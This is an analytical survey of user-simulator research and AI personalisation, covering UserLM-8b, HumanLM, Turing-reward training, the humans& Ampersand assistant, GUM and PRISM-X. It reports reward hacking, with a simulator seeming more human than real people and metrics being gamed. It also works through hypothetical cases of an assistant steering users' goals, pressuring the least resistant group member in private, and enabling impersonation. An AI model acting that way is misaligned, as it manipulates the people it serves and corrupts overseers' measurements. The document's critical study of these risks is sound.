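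In the best-known experiment, a simulated user asked GPT-4o for help with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no real people attempted these tasks, so GPT-4o's score with real users is unknown. UserLM-8b also passed on 76.7% of the necessary information, compared with 84.7% for the GPT-4o simulator, and far more often added demands that weren't in the task, such as avoiding certain built-in functions. Real users do this too, but some of the drop may come from UserLM-8b misstating the tasks.

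The τ-bench results suggest that this is a real concern. Zhou and colleagues included UserLM-8b and three other specially trained simulators, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. They attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role-play instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. If mathematics and programming are similar, GPT-4o's score with real users would lie between 57.4% and 74.6%.

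### HumanLM: guessing the state behind the reply

UserLM-8b imitates users in general, while *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) aims to imitate specific people. The paper argues that training a model to copy someone's words teaches it the wrong things. For example, if a woman often objects to government policies in sarcastic comments full of emojis, a model that learns to reproduce her comments may pick up the emojis and miss the objection. In the paper's experiments, models trained by imitation matched people's tone well but frequently took the opposite side of the argument from the person they were imitating.

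HumanLM is therefore also trained to describe the person's state of mind along six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. Value and stance are separate because people don't always act on their general values in a particular situation. Someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. When HumanLM replies to a news story about a slow rescue, for example, it first writes out reasoning about the person's empathy for the victims and anger at the delay, and then writes a comment that fits those states.

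During training, a second language model acts as judge. It reads what the real person wrote and scores each proposed state from 0 to 1 for consistency with that text. It also scores complete replies. Scoring the states separately gives the simulator clearer feedback. If only the whole reply were scored, a comment with the right emotion but the wrong stance could score as high as one with the reverse, and the score would not show which part to fix.

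The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The model produces a group of outputs for one input, each receives a reward r, and the method calculates how far each is above or below the group's average:

advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four attempts receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last attempt more probable and the first less probable. It doesn't reinforce or discourage the attempts that received 0.4, but it would strongly reinforce an attempt with that reward in a group where the others received 0.1.

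Wu and colleagues also had the judge compare all the attempts in a group side by side. When it scored them one at a time, it might give full marks both to "direct, without explanation" and to a much more exact description of someone mocking politicians.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) found that standard GRPO made simulators worse at keeping secrets, while a method that added written criticism preserved this ability better. This matters because real users withhold information and assistants playing users don't.

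To test HumanLM, the researchers built a benchmark, Humanual, from 216,000 responses by 26,000 people. It includes YouTube comments on news, Amazon book reviews, Reddit advice on personal problems, political comments on Medium, chats with assistants, and e-mails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For most sources, a language model wrote a profile of each person from up to 20 of their early responses. The simulator then had to reply as that person to something new.

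HumanLM beat the best alternative on each source by 16.3% on average. But the absolute scores were very low. On a scale where 100 means a full match with what the person expressed, HumanLM averaged 13.2 and the untrained model it started from averaged 9.5. On the chat portion, HumanLM scored 6.1 and UserLM-8b scored 2.5.

People judged HumanLM more favorably in a separate study, in which 111 participants answered some questions about themselves, wrote a reply to a Reddit post, and then compared it with replies from three simulators. HumanLM's reply was the most similar 41.4% of the time, against about 33% by chance, and its average rating was 6.5 out of 10. The paper is inconsistent about how many participants found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, giving 55.9% in one place and 68.6% in another. Even an untrained version of the model that reasoned before replying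 had the most similar reply 30.6% of the time. Many people probably give much the same advice about a given family quarrel, so the test is easier than it sounds.

### Hiding parts of the persona

Real profiles are often incomplete. In *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators*, Choi describes addressing this by randomly hiding parts of the persona during training. The persona has five fields: demographics, interests, values, communication and statistics. Each field has a 60% chance of being hidden in each training example, so the simulator typically sees two of the five. If fields are hidden independently, it sees none about 8% of the time.

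Dropout training improved HumanLM's score on the Reddit advice task by 15%, even with the full persona available. With only one persona field, the simulator kept 86–90% of its performance. When Choi instead removed 90% of the lines within the fields, the simulator kept 92%, compared with 84% for HumanLM without dropout training.

A simulator that does almost as well without nine-tenths of a person's profile may be filling in the rest. If so, keeping most of your profile private would offer little protection. But the profile may never have contributed much, and the simulator may mainly be predicting how people in general respond to the post. Comparing it with a simulator given someone else's profile would help to tell these explanations apart.

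### Turing rewards: training against a judge

Both earlier methods compare the simulator's output with the one thing the person wrote. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that the person could have said many other things. Their method, Turing-RL, rewards the simulator for any reply the person might plausibly have written.

It takes its name from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if an evaluator can't tell it from a human. The judge, a large language model, reads the person's earlier messages and the current conversation. It then sees two replies in random order, one from the person and one from the simulator, and rates which is more likely to be the real one. A score s of 1 means that the judge favours the real reply, 4 that it can't tell, and 7 that it favours the simulator's. The reward is:

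reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

A reply that the judge can't tell from the real one gets a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give the same reward of 0.67, so there is no extra reward for seeming much more human than the real person. The researchers added this cap because the simulator did this in preliminary experiments. This is an example of reward hacking, where a model finds a way to raise its score without getting better at the intended task.

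They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on chats with assistants and, separately, on Reddit discussions, then tested it on people it had not seen in training. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated its replies more human-like than those of every rival, including GPT-5, whose replies tended to be wordy and hedged.

The researchers also showed 360 people a user's history and two replies and asked which was real. The table gives how often they picked the simulator's:

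| Training | Chats | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

In chats, people took the Turing-trained simulator for the real user more often than they picked the real user (95% confidence interval 52% to 62%). This is probably not chance, and it suggests the cap did not entirely prevent the simulator from seeming more human than people. On Reddit, the Turing reward had no detectable advantage over the reward for similar content. Wang and colleagues adapted the similar-content reward from HumanLM but left out the hidden states, so the comparison doesn't show that Turing rewards beat HumanLM's full method.

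### How realism is scored, and how a simulator can game the score

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) ÷ 6

D1 to D4 cover the customer's communication style and how they share information, ask for clarification and react to errors. ECE measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its success rate with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. One group of people scores 92.7 when compared with another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

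The four D scores come mostly from counting words and patterns. For each feature, the index divides twice the smaller value by the sum of the human and simulator values. People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49%, so GPT-4o gets 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49) = 48%. A simulator that was polite in 15.3% of its messages would get 100%, even if it was polite at times when real users would not be. Averages also hide variety, since a group of identical, moderately impatient simulated customers can have the same average as a mixed group of real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tries to solve this second problem by grouping behaviour into clusters and comparing how real and simulated users are distributed across them.

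The index was difficult to game with a handwritten prompt. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini in a prompt how real customers differ from simulated ones, some features moved towards the human values, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from an automated search. Its method, Persona Policies, adds written instructions to a simulator without retraining it. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates these instructions, and the search keeps the highest-scoring versions. Vague ideas such as "be terse" became concrete rules, such as answering only one requested detail at a time. In one retail test, the average of D1 to D4 rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people.

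The search optimised a classifier's judgement of 19 word-based features drawn from the same four categories, so higher scores on them were expected. As a precaution, Chopra and colleagues also rewarded coverage of the range of real customers' behaviour, which penalises personas that fool the classifier by behaving unlike any real customer. As a further check, they ran a blind test in which 16 annotators judged 87 conversations. The annotators labelled the customer as human 80.4% of the time with Persona Policies and 46.5% with the default simulator. The classifier's scores correlated with these labels at 0.49, so the classifier captures part of what people respond to but misses a good deal.

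This seems to contradict *AutoSim*'s finding that prompts can't close the gap, but the studies used different tasks and tests. Persona Policies also searched far beyond a few hand-made prompts, and it still closed only part of the gap.

Training with more realistic simulated customers also seems to help agents. An agent trained with Persona Policies completed 75% of ordinary retail tasks, compared with 67.5% for one trained only with the default simulator, a difference equivalent to three tasks out of 40. With deliberately difficult customers, the average completion rate was 25%, compared with 21.3%. All the customers were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would serve real people better.

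Researchers still disagree about which simulators are realistic. UserLM-8b beat GPT-4o on all six of its creators' behavioural tests, but it scores 62.0 on the USI to GPT-4o's 71.2. A version of HumanLM trained on opinions scores 46.9. These rankings can be partly reconciled, because a τ-bench customer has to keep track of detailed instructions, while UserLM-8b learned from one vague summary per chat and HumanLM from comments on posts. A low USI score may therefore reflect difficulty with the assignment as much as unrealistic behaviour.

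Later results have not settled the matter. In June, *OdysSim* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the weakest simulators at matching people's behaviour in customer service, but the most human-like of the frontier models in another comparison. In October, *MIMESIS* (2026) reported a new 9-billion-weight simulator that scored 65.7 on a broad index called SOUL, barely ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 64.9. On the Fidelity Index, it led by 94.0 to 80.6. A developer who reports only one index can therefore pick a flattering one.

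### From sounding like a person to understanding their goals

Experiments with Turing rewards suggest that a model can write just like someone without understanding what that person wants. In one set of tests, the Turing-trained simulator's replies scored only 4.7% for similarity to what the person had really said in chats, and 3.3% on Reddit. Low similarity is partly to be expected, since people could have said many things. But when the researchers removed the user's message history and left only a short persona describing their style and habits, the replies stayed about as human-like but became less similar to the real ones.

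In one example, the real user abruptly changed the subject, as people often do with chatbots. Every model, including the Turing-trained one, gave a plausible reply that stayed on the old topic.

A stricter test is whether a simulated person changes in the way the real one would. *StudentSim* (2026), a Microsoft Research project, trains simulators of individual students so that developers can try out AI tutors on them. It scores resemblance to the student separately from response to teaching. For 30 chess players, the results were:

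| Simulator | Resembles the player | Responds to teaching |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Maia2, a chess model that imitates human play | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

Maia2 resembles the players nearly as well as StudentSim does but responds poorly to teaching, while GPT-5.4 responds well to teaching but resembles the players poorly. A developer who checked only resemblance would have chosen Maia2 over GPT-5.4 and ended up with a simulated student that hardly learns.

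The τ-bench study contains a similar mismatch. Claude 3 Haiku had the least human communication style of the 16 models in the main results, but its ratings of the agent were the closest to people's. So a model can rate a service somewhat as customers do without sounding like a customer. *SimulatorArena* is more favourable to simulators that have a profile of the user. Their ratings of assistants agreed closely with those of real users across 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. Such simulators may well be good enough to predict whether people will be satisfied with an answer.

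HumanLM comes closest to modelling goals directly, and on the Reddit advice task, replies that matched the person's goal and stance also tended to match their actual comment overall. But a language-model judge inferred those goals from the same comment it used to score the reply, and nobody asked the Reddit users what their goals were. HumanLM therefore learns what a language model infers about an author from a comment. If a man recommends forgiveness because he regrets his own divorce but never mentions it, this training cannot reward the simulator for discovering that reason.

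UserLM-8b learned to predict a user's messages from a summary of what the user wanted, so it estimates how probable a message is given a goal, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A developer could in principle use it to infer a goal by listing several possible goals and checking which makes the user's actual message most probable. Receiving the summary halved the model's perplexity on the separate set of chats, from 14.9 to 7.4, so messages do carry some information about goals. However, GPT-4o wrote those summaries after reading the entire conversation, so part of the improvement may come from details that leaked into them. The goals are also of the type "get help with a cover letter", and don't include whether the user would, on reflection, be better off sending the letter as it is.

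### Impersonation and fraud

A model can pretend to be someone without understanding their deeper goals. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a specific person is "by construction well suited to impersonation". It could fabricate messages from real individuals or let fraudsters run many such deceptions at once. In the chat tests, their simulator worked from only two to four earlier conversations.

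The participants who mistook the simulator for the real user were strangers reading a short history. A sister or an old colleague would know facts the simulator lacks and might notice a mistake. But a bank employee or a new business contact would be in much the same position as the participants, or a worse one if they had no earlier messages to compare.

Wang and colleagues think the benefits outweigh the risks and propose watermarking simulated text and developing better detectors. A watermark helps only if the person running the simulator leaves it in. Detectors also have trouble, and the one used to test UserLM-8b scored the model's messages as nearly as likely to be human-written as messages from real people. UserLM-8b imitates users in general and would need further training to copy a particular person. Microsoft has released it for download, and Naous and colleagues suggest it as a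 starting point for more personalised simulators.

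## humans&: training an assistant on simulated people to coordinate groups

The company humans& uses simulated people to train Ampersand, an assistant for groups whose members may want different things. The company's simulator, Persimmon, plays the people, and Ampersand learns by working with many of them over simulated months.

### What the company set out to do

Ramakrishnan (2026) names Eric Zelikman and Georges Harik as the founders in *Announcing our investment in humans&*. Zelikman came from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Harik was one of Google's first employees. Scale Venture Partners, the investment firm where Ramakrishnan works, also lists Andi Peng, Yuchen He and Noah Goodman on its page *Humans&*. Goodman, a Stanford psychologist and computer scientist, is known for mathematical models of how people work out what others mean.

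On 20 January 2026 the company announced a $480 million seed round at a valuation of $4.48 billion. NeuronFeed's *humans&* calls it one of the largest seed rounds ever and names Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and GV among the investors. Briefly's *Eric Zelikman, a top AI researcher who departed xAI in September* reported that Zelikman had wanted to raise $1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion.

TechCrunch's article on the funding round, *Humans& thinks coordination is the next frontier for AI*, describes the company's goal as a "central nervous system" for an economy of people and AI. According to the article, chatbots mostly help one user at a time, while real collaboration involves competing priorities and decisions that someone has to track for a long time.

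Zelikman thinks this takes detailed knowledge of individuals. *Raising a Billion* (2025) quotes him as wanting AI that understands "different people's goals, different people's ambitions, different people's values". A Todaii News report on the company adds "recognizing individual weaknesses", but the English is translated from Japanese, so the words are probably not exactly Zelikman's. The idea is reasonable enough in context, since a coordinator who knows that one colleague always underestimates how long a job will take can plan around it. If the coordinator also knows that another colleague can't bear to disappoint people, it can protect her from extra work or exploit her by giving her all of it.

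According to the summary of No Priors' *Humans&* (2025), a podcast interview with Zelikman, he thinks current assistants treat conversations as single turns, which leads to sycophancy and a failure to build trust. He wants models that keep track of a person's long-term goals and take account of, say, an upcoming event without a reminder. The obstacle is that data on people and AI systems interacting over long periods is hard to collect, for much the same reason that slow-moving diseases are hard to study.

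### How the training works

Zelikman's earlier research suggests why simulated people are attractive for this training. His method STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) has a model attempt problems and trains it on the attempts that reach the correct answer. That works for arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer, but there is no answer key for whether a team had a good quarter. A simulator can provide a similar check without a three-month wait. The developer gives each simulated person a goal at the start, runs the simulation, and checks at the end whether the person achieved it.

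humans& trains Ampersand this way, using reinforcement learning on Persimmon's simulated people. The company released the first version, Ampersand v0.1, on 20 October 2026, along with two products, Boba and a version of the model for tutoring. Scale Venture Partners says that humans& trains its models "from the ground up", but for v0.1 the company started from GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Much of Ampersand's knowledge and many of its habits therefore come from Z.ai's training.

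Simulating months of interaction takes a lot of computing power. If ten people exchange messages with each other and the assistant, and each person writes 20 a day for 90 days, one run contains 18,000 messages. With GRPO, HumanLM's training method, comparing eight attempts once would take 144,000 messages. These numbers are invented, but they fit Todaii News's report that the company's approach needs far more computing power than ordinary training.

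Long runs also make it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions mattered. If a simulated team meets its deadline, a reminder the assistant sent in week two may be the reason, or the team may have succeeded despite the assistant. Reinforcement learning deals with this by averaging over many runs, and it tends to need more runs when each one is longer.

Ampersand can also choose to say nothing in a group chat. This is a bigger departure than it sounds, since developers train ordinary assistants to answer every message. In principle, an assistant that maximises reward should speak only if

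expected reward if it speaks > expected reward if it stays silent

In a chat of five people, a comment might benefit one person by 0.3 but waste the attention of the other four, a loss of 0.1 each. The total is then −0.1, so silence is better. To judge this, the assistant has to estimate how all five will react, so it relies on its user models as much when it decides to keep quiet as when it gives advice.

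### The company's figures

humans& reports how well simulated people achieve their goals when Ampersand assists them. This measure is the closest to what the company trained the model for, and no real users are involved. It shows whether the training worked on its own terms. It is much weaker evidence about real groups, because an assistant can learn tricks that work only on the simulator. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, an essay by researchers who build such simulators, warns that if some adversarial prompt can force a simulated user to cooperate, reinforcement learning at sufficient scale will find it. Real people wouldn't cooperate in the same way.

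The simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were already too polite and too forthcoming without any such pressure. This may be a bigger problem in groups. If everyone in a simulated team is reasonable and says what they want, the assistant will get little practice with the quarrels a coordinator is needed to settle.

On a measure called Teamwork, Ampersand scored lower than Claude Fable, Anthropic's general-purpose model. This counts somewhat against the company's case that general-purpose models are bad at teamwork, but it doesn't show that the training failed. Claude Fable may have started from a stronger base than Ampersand's, GLM-5.3, and a good enough general model might coordinate people well without special training. Comparing Ampersand with GLM-5.3 would separate the effect of the training from the strength of the base model.

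The company also reports unwanted coaching, where the assistant offers guidance that people did not ask for. One might expect this from training that rewards the assistant when people reach their goals. Such a reward encourages it to try to move people towards a goal in every conversation, even when someone may only want to complain about a bad week at work.

The tutor version scored 0.754 against 0.500, according to humans&. If both numbers are averages on the same scale, the tutor scored about 50% higher than whatever it was compared with. If they come from a head-to-head comparison, in which two equally good tutors would each score 0.500, the tutor won about three times in four. Either result would be large, but how much it means for real pupils depends on whether simulated students learn as real ones do, and not every simulator in the *StudentSim* tests did.

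In November 2026 humans& reported that a newer simulator, Persimmon Ultra, scored 48% on the company's own Turing-style test. If judges saw a real and a simulated person side by side and had to pick the real one, that is very close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. If they saw one at a time and said whether it was human, 48% means little without knowing how often they said real people were human. Chopra and colleagues' annotators, who saw one at a time, took even the default simulator for human nearly half the time.

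Even a perfect result on short exchanges would be weak evidence that a simulated person stays accurate over months. Suppose a simulated person has a 1% chance at each exchange of doing something important that the real person would never do. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one over 200 exchanges is 87%. The figure also came out after Ampersand v0.1, so it may not describe the simulator that trained the assistant.

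Ampersand v0.1 hasn't been in real use long enough for anyone to know whether its long-term training works. By early December 2026, it had been public for less than seven weeks, which is shorter than the simulated periods it trained on. The most informative experiment would be to train several assistants from the same base model, each with a different simulator, and then test them with real groups. That would measure Persimmon by the quality of the assistant it produces rather than by how human its messages sound.

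### Who decides what a simulated person wants

Every simulated person needs a goal before the assistant can earn a reward for helping with it. Somebody at humans&, or a language model following the company's specifications, has to choose that goal. Real people often have no single, settled goal. A woman may say she wants a promotion, dread the longer hours, and mostly want her father to stop asking about it. If her simulated counterpart has the goal "get promoted", the assistant earns the full reward for a result she might regret.

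A company could try to simulate more realistic people, with vague and conflicting goals, but it would face the same difficulty in deciding how to score the outcome. Having a language model infer the goals from people's writing, as HumanLM's developers did, doesn't remove this difficulty. The choice of goals also depends on what occurs to the simulation's designers. Employees of a well-funded start-up may be inclined to think that everyone is trying to achieve something, and an assistant trained only with ambitious simulated people could well mistake contentment for a lack of direction.

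### Does a long-term reward teach steering?

Zelikman's case for long-term training is strongest against sycophancy. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less than immediate ones, multiplying by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose flattering a user about a business plan earns 0.6 today and nothing afterwards, while frank criticism earns 0.3 today and 1.0 after twelve weeks, when the improved plan succeeds. With a weekly γ of 0.9, the criticism is worth 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58, slightly less than flattery. With a γ of 0.99, it is worth 1.19, about twice as much as flattery, so an assistant that gives enough weight to later rewards has good reason to be frank.

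The assistant also has an incentive to change the user's goals. Suppose a man wants to run a marathon and has a 40% chance of managing it, but would have a 90% chance of managing a 5-kilometre run. Suppose also that the assistant has an 80% chance of persuading him to switch. If it is rewarded when he achieves whatever goal he holds at the end, trying to persuade him has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, compared with 0.40 for helping him train for the marathon. It could persuade him without lying, just by mentioning knee injuries more often than the evidence warrants over several months, which is over-persuasion.

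The developer can prevent this by fixing the goal at the start, but then the assistant earns no reward when the man changes his mind for good reasons. If he discovers in week five that he hates running, the reward favours keeping him at it. A better rule would accept changes that he would have made without the assistant's pressure. Simulation helps here because the developer can run the same person again without the assistant and see whether his goal still changes. But the comparison is only as accurate as the simulation of how he changes his mind, which is among the hardest things for a simulator to get right.

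In the No Priors interview, Zelikman argues that people should stay involved, and he criticises the industry's habit of removing them for efficiency, partly because they can correct an AI system's mistakes. Human correction works for many errors, but it helps less when a system gradually steers someone, because the person who would have to notice the mistake is the one whose judgement has shifted.

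### Whose interest wins when members disagree

An assistant for one person can try to serve that person, but an assistant for a group needs some rule for weighing people against each other, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Suppose a manager and two engineers, Tom and Lena, are deciding whether to keep a deadline. Lena has a new baby. The invented numbers below show how well each option suits each person.

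| | Keep the deadline | Delay by two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Tom | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Lena | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | **0.57** | 0.53 |
| Average, with the manager counted twice | **0.65** | 0.50 |
| Worst-off member | 0.1 | **0.4** |

An assistant that maximises the average narrowly favours keeping the deadline. If the manager counts double, perhaps because the manager's department pays for the software, it strongly favours keeping it. An assistant that prioritises the worst-off member recommends the delay. All three rules are defensible in some settings, and the engineers would have trouble telling from the recommendation which one the assistant was using.

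Scale Venture Partners says that the company's models will "negotiate tradeoffs", a task in which knowledge of people's weaknesses becomes dangerous. Suppose the assistant's reward depends on the group reaching agreement, and it estimates that under gentle pressure the manager would give way 10% of the time and Lena 70% of the time. Pressing Lena is then the more efficient way to reach agreement. The assistant could send her a kind private message about how much the others are counting on her, and the group chat would then show a cheerful consensus. This could happen even if the assistant didn't favour the manager, because a reward for agreement is enough to direct the pressure at whoever resists it least, and over many decisions the same person would keep losing.

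A human mediator can do this too, but people can usually choose their mediator and share their experiences with one another. An assistant that talks to everyone separately has more information than any one of them. If a freelancer would accept $3,000 for a job and the client would pay up to $5,000, an assistant that has learned both figures can get them to agree on any price in between. The price it chooses can shift up to $2,000 from one to the other, and both may leave satisfied.

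### What an employer could learn

An assistant that stays silent still reads the chat, so the option to keep quiet limits interruptions but not what the assistant learns about people. The months-long memory that makes it useful also lets small disclosures accumulate. In a workplace, the employer is usually the operator and may control the account.

The obvious risk is that a manager asks the assistant which team members are unhappy or likely to leave. A developer can train the assistant to refuse, but this only works if it refuses for everyone. If it confirms that Tom is staying but declines to discuss Lena, the manager can infer that Lena may leave.

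It is harder to stop information from leaking through the coordination itself. Suppose Lena has told the assistant in confidence that she is applying for other jobs, and the manager asks it to propose a leader for a year-long project. A good plan would have someone else lead. Suppose also that 10% of staff are about to leave, and that the assistant passes over 90% of them and 20% of everyone else. A manager who sees Lena passed over can use Bayes' rule to raise the probability that she is leaving from 10% to 33% (0.09 ÷ 0.27). The assistant could protect her completely only by ignoring what she said, but then it would put someone in charge who is about to leave. People who confide in a shared assistant are therefore relying on it to make slightly worse plans for the group in order to protect them.

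Employers may not need a chat assistant. Stanford University (2026) describes a separate project by Goldberg and Wang, two researchers who won $100,000 and access to Google DeepMind's resources. Their proposed "Large Coordination Model" would learn from anonymised workplace data, including calendars and emails, to predict the next event in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Anonymising the data protects people better in a study of many companies than inside one team of eight, where the pattern of someone's meetings is often enough to identify them.

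## Adapting an assistant to one person: PRISM-X and the longitudinal study of personalisation

Even an assistant with a single user has to work out what that user wants. Developers mostly train assistants on preferences pooled from many people, but researchers have recently tested several ways to adapt assistants to individuals.

### What pooling loses

To train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, A and B, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula:

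P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, in A's favour. A system that always picks the higher-scoring answer gives everyone A, including the 40% who prefer B.

The gap would also be 0.41 if everybody were nearly indifferent and chose A 60% of the time. Giving everyone A would then do little harm. But if people have firm and opposite tastes, the same 40% get the wrong answer every time, and no one can detect this from the pooled scores.

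Suppose a system predicts each person's type correctly with probability p. It then gives a share p of people what they prefer, so it beats pooling only when p exceeds 0.6. If 90% of people preferred A, p would have to exceed 0.9. Personalisation therefore helps most when people are evenly divided or the system predicts their types accurately.

Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. In this example, that is true only if the guesses are perfect. Personalising with p at 0.75 may well be fairer, but it makes the majority worse off. They go from always getting the right answer to getting it 75% of the time, while the minority goes from never getting it to getting it 75% of the time.

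Gârbacea has a stronger answer to the objection that most users seem satisfied, which is that they have never tried an assistant adapted to them and so have nothing to compare theirs with. Gârbacea would let style, tone and level of detail vary freely, keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone, and add safeguards when personalisation involves people's values.

### Learning about a person from their screen

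Most commercial assistants personalise their answers using stored text, which usually comes from what the user has told them. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns by watching the user's computer instead. Two of the researchers, Park and Bernstein, co-founded Simile.

The general user model, or GUM, takes screenshots as the user types and clicks. One AI model turns the screenshots into text, and another writes statements about the person, giving its reasoning and a confidence score for each. For example, a wedding invitation on the screen supports the statement "User is invited to friend's wedding", with a confidence of 1.0, and the more speculative claim that the user needs a suit, with a confidence of 0.4. GUM also rates how quickly each statement will go out of date, since "is eating ice cream" expires sooner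 than "is a PhD student".

When the system writes a new statement, it looks up related ones and revises them. In one of the paper's examples, the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, then sends some to a colleague during a meeting. The system merges these observations into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises its confidence from 6 to 10 out of 10.

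An assistant called Gumbo uses these statements to decide when to offer help. It estimates the probability P that a suggestion is useful, the benefit B if it is, the cost C₁ of an unwanted interruption, and the cost C₂ of withholding a useful suggestion. It interrupts if

P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

which simplifies to P > C₁ ÷ (B + C₁ + C₂). With a benefit of 5, an interruption cost of 3 and a withholding cost of 2, Gumbo speaks up when P is above 0.3. All four numbers are a language model's estimates, so if the model overrates its suggestions, Gumbo will interrupt too often. The researchers found that too many suggestions still got through, and limited Gumbo to one a minute.

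Eighteen people each gave GUM 200 of their e-mails and judged the accuracy of a sample of its statements. They marked 76% as correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. The researchers call GUM well calibrated, citing a Brier score of 0.17 (the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, where 0 is perfect). However, giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18.

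Five people then ran Gumbo on their computers for five days. They marked 79% of the sampled statements as correct, but Gumbo's confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.17 from assigning 79% confidence to every statement. An application that relied on these ratings would therefore have done better to ignore them. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence.

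The statements could be quite intimate. One said that a participant was unhappy with their job, and another that a participant might be stressed by unread e-mails. Each participant marked the statement about them as correct. One participant said they would never have installed the program without knowing and trusting the researcher. Yet some participants soon forgot it was running, and two of the five wanted to keep it.

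GUM has a filter meant to block anything the user wouldn't expect it to record. In the e-mail test, participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. Some of these statements named participants' friends. Three were flagged by one participant, who traced the problem to a phishing e-mail that GUM had treated as evidence of the participant's own interests. A stranger can therefore change what GUM infers about someone by writing to them.

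Shaikh and colleagues warn that others could use such a model for persuasion, advertising or surveillance, and recommend keeping it on the user's machine. For their tests, they ran the AI models on servers only the research team could access. A later system, described in *Behavior Latticing* (2026), infers people's motivations from screenshots, and its assistant can read and change their files and calendar. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes an agent that watches the screen and receives a record of whether the user accepted, dismissed or ignored its recent suggestions.

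### Starting from a person's values

A questionnaire is a more open way to learn what someone cares about. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a 57-question survey that measures 19 values, such as achievement, security, tolerance and caring for others. They chose 152 profiles, as different from one another as possible, from the answers of 959 Americans.

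The system doesn't use all 19 values for every question. A language model first rates how relevant each value v is to the question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then calculates

score(v) = importance to the user × relevance to the question

and picks the two highest. Importance is measured against the user's own average, so it can be negative. Suppose someone asks whether to accept a promotion in another city. If achievement has an importance of 0.8 and a relevance of 1, it scores 0.8. If tradition has an importance of 1.2 but no relevance, it scores 0.

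Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared several ways of using the profiles on invented dilemmas. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and they correlated these ratings with the user's priorities:

| What the assistant had | Match with the user's values (correlation) | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
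| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| A prompt based on the relevant values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| The same prompt and weights trained for those values | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Demographics made practically no difference. The full profile was also less useful than a selection from it, probably because the irrelevant values diluted the relevant ones.

People may hardly notice the difference, though. When 51 participants rated how strongly answers expressed the chosen values, the prompt raised the average only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The researchers didn't run this check on the best-performing method, and they didn't ask the people the profiles described whether they preferred the adapted answers.

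The method also worked less well for people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' usual training to be caring and cautious interferes. They also warn that advice that matches someone's values is likely to be more persuasive to them, whether or not it's in their interest.

### PRISM-X: 530 people judge models trained on their own choices

Developers can also train a model directly on the choices a person has made. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) is the most thorough test of this with real people. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries each gave about 46 ratings of AI answers for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to try models trained on those ratings.

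The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. It gives each answer y the score

r(y) = β × log(probability of y under the new model ÷ probability of y under the original)

where β is a constant. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the new model's weights to make people's actual choices more probable. In effect, the model learns to produce the preferred answers more often and the rejected ones less often.

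The researchers trained one model on all users' pooled choices, and another that also learned ten "soft tokens" for each user. Soft tokens are lists of numbers that the model receives before the user's message, as if they were words. Each user's soft tokens are a different mixture of components shared by all users, so what the model learns from one person can help it with others who have similar tastes.

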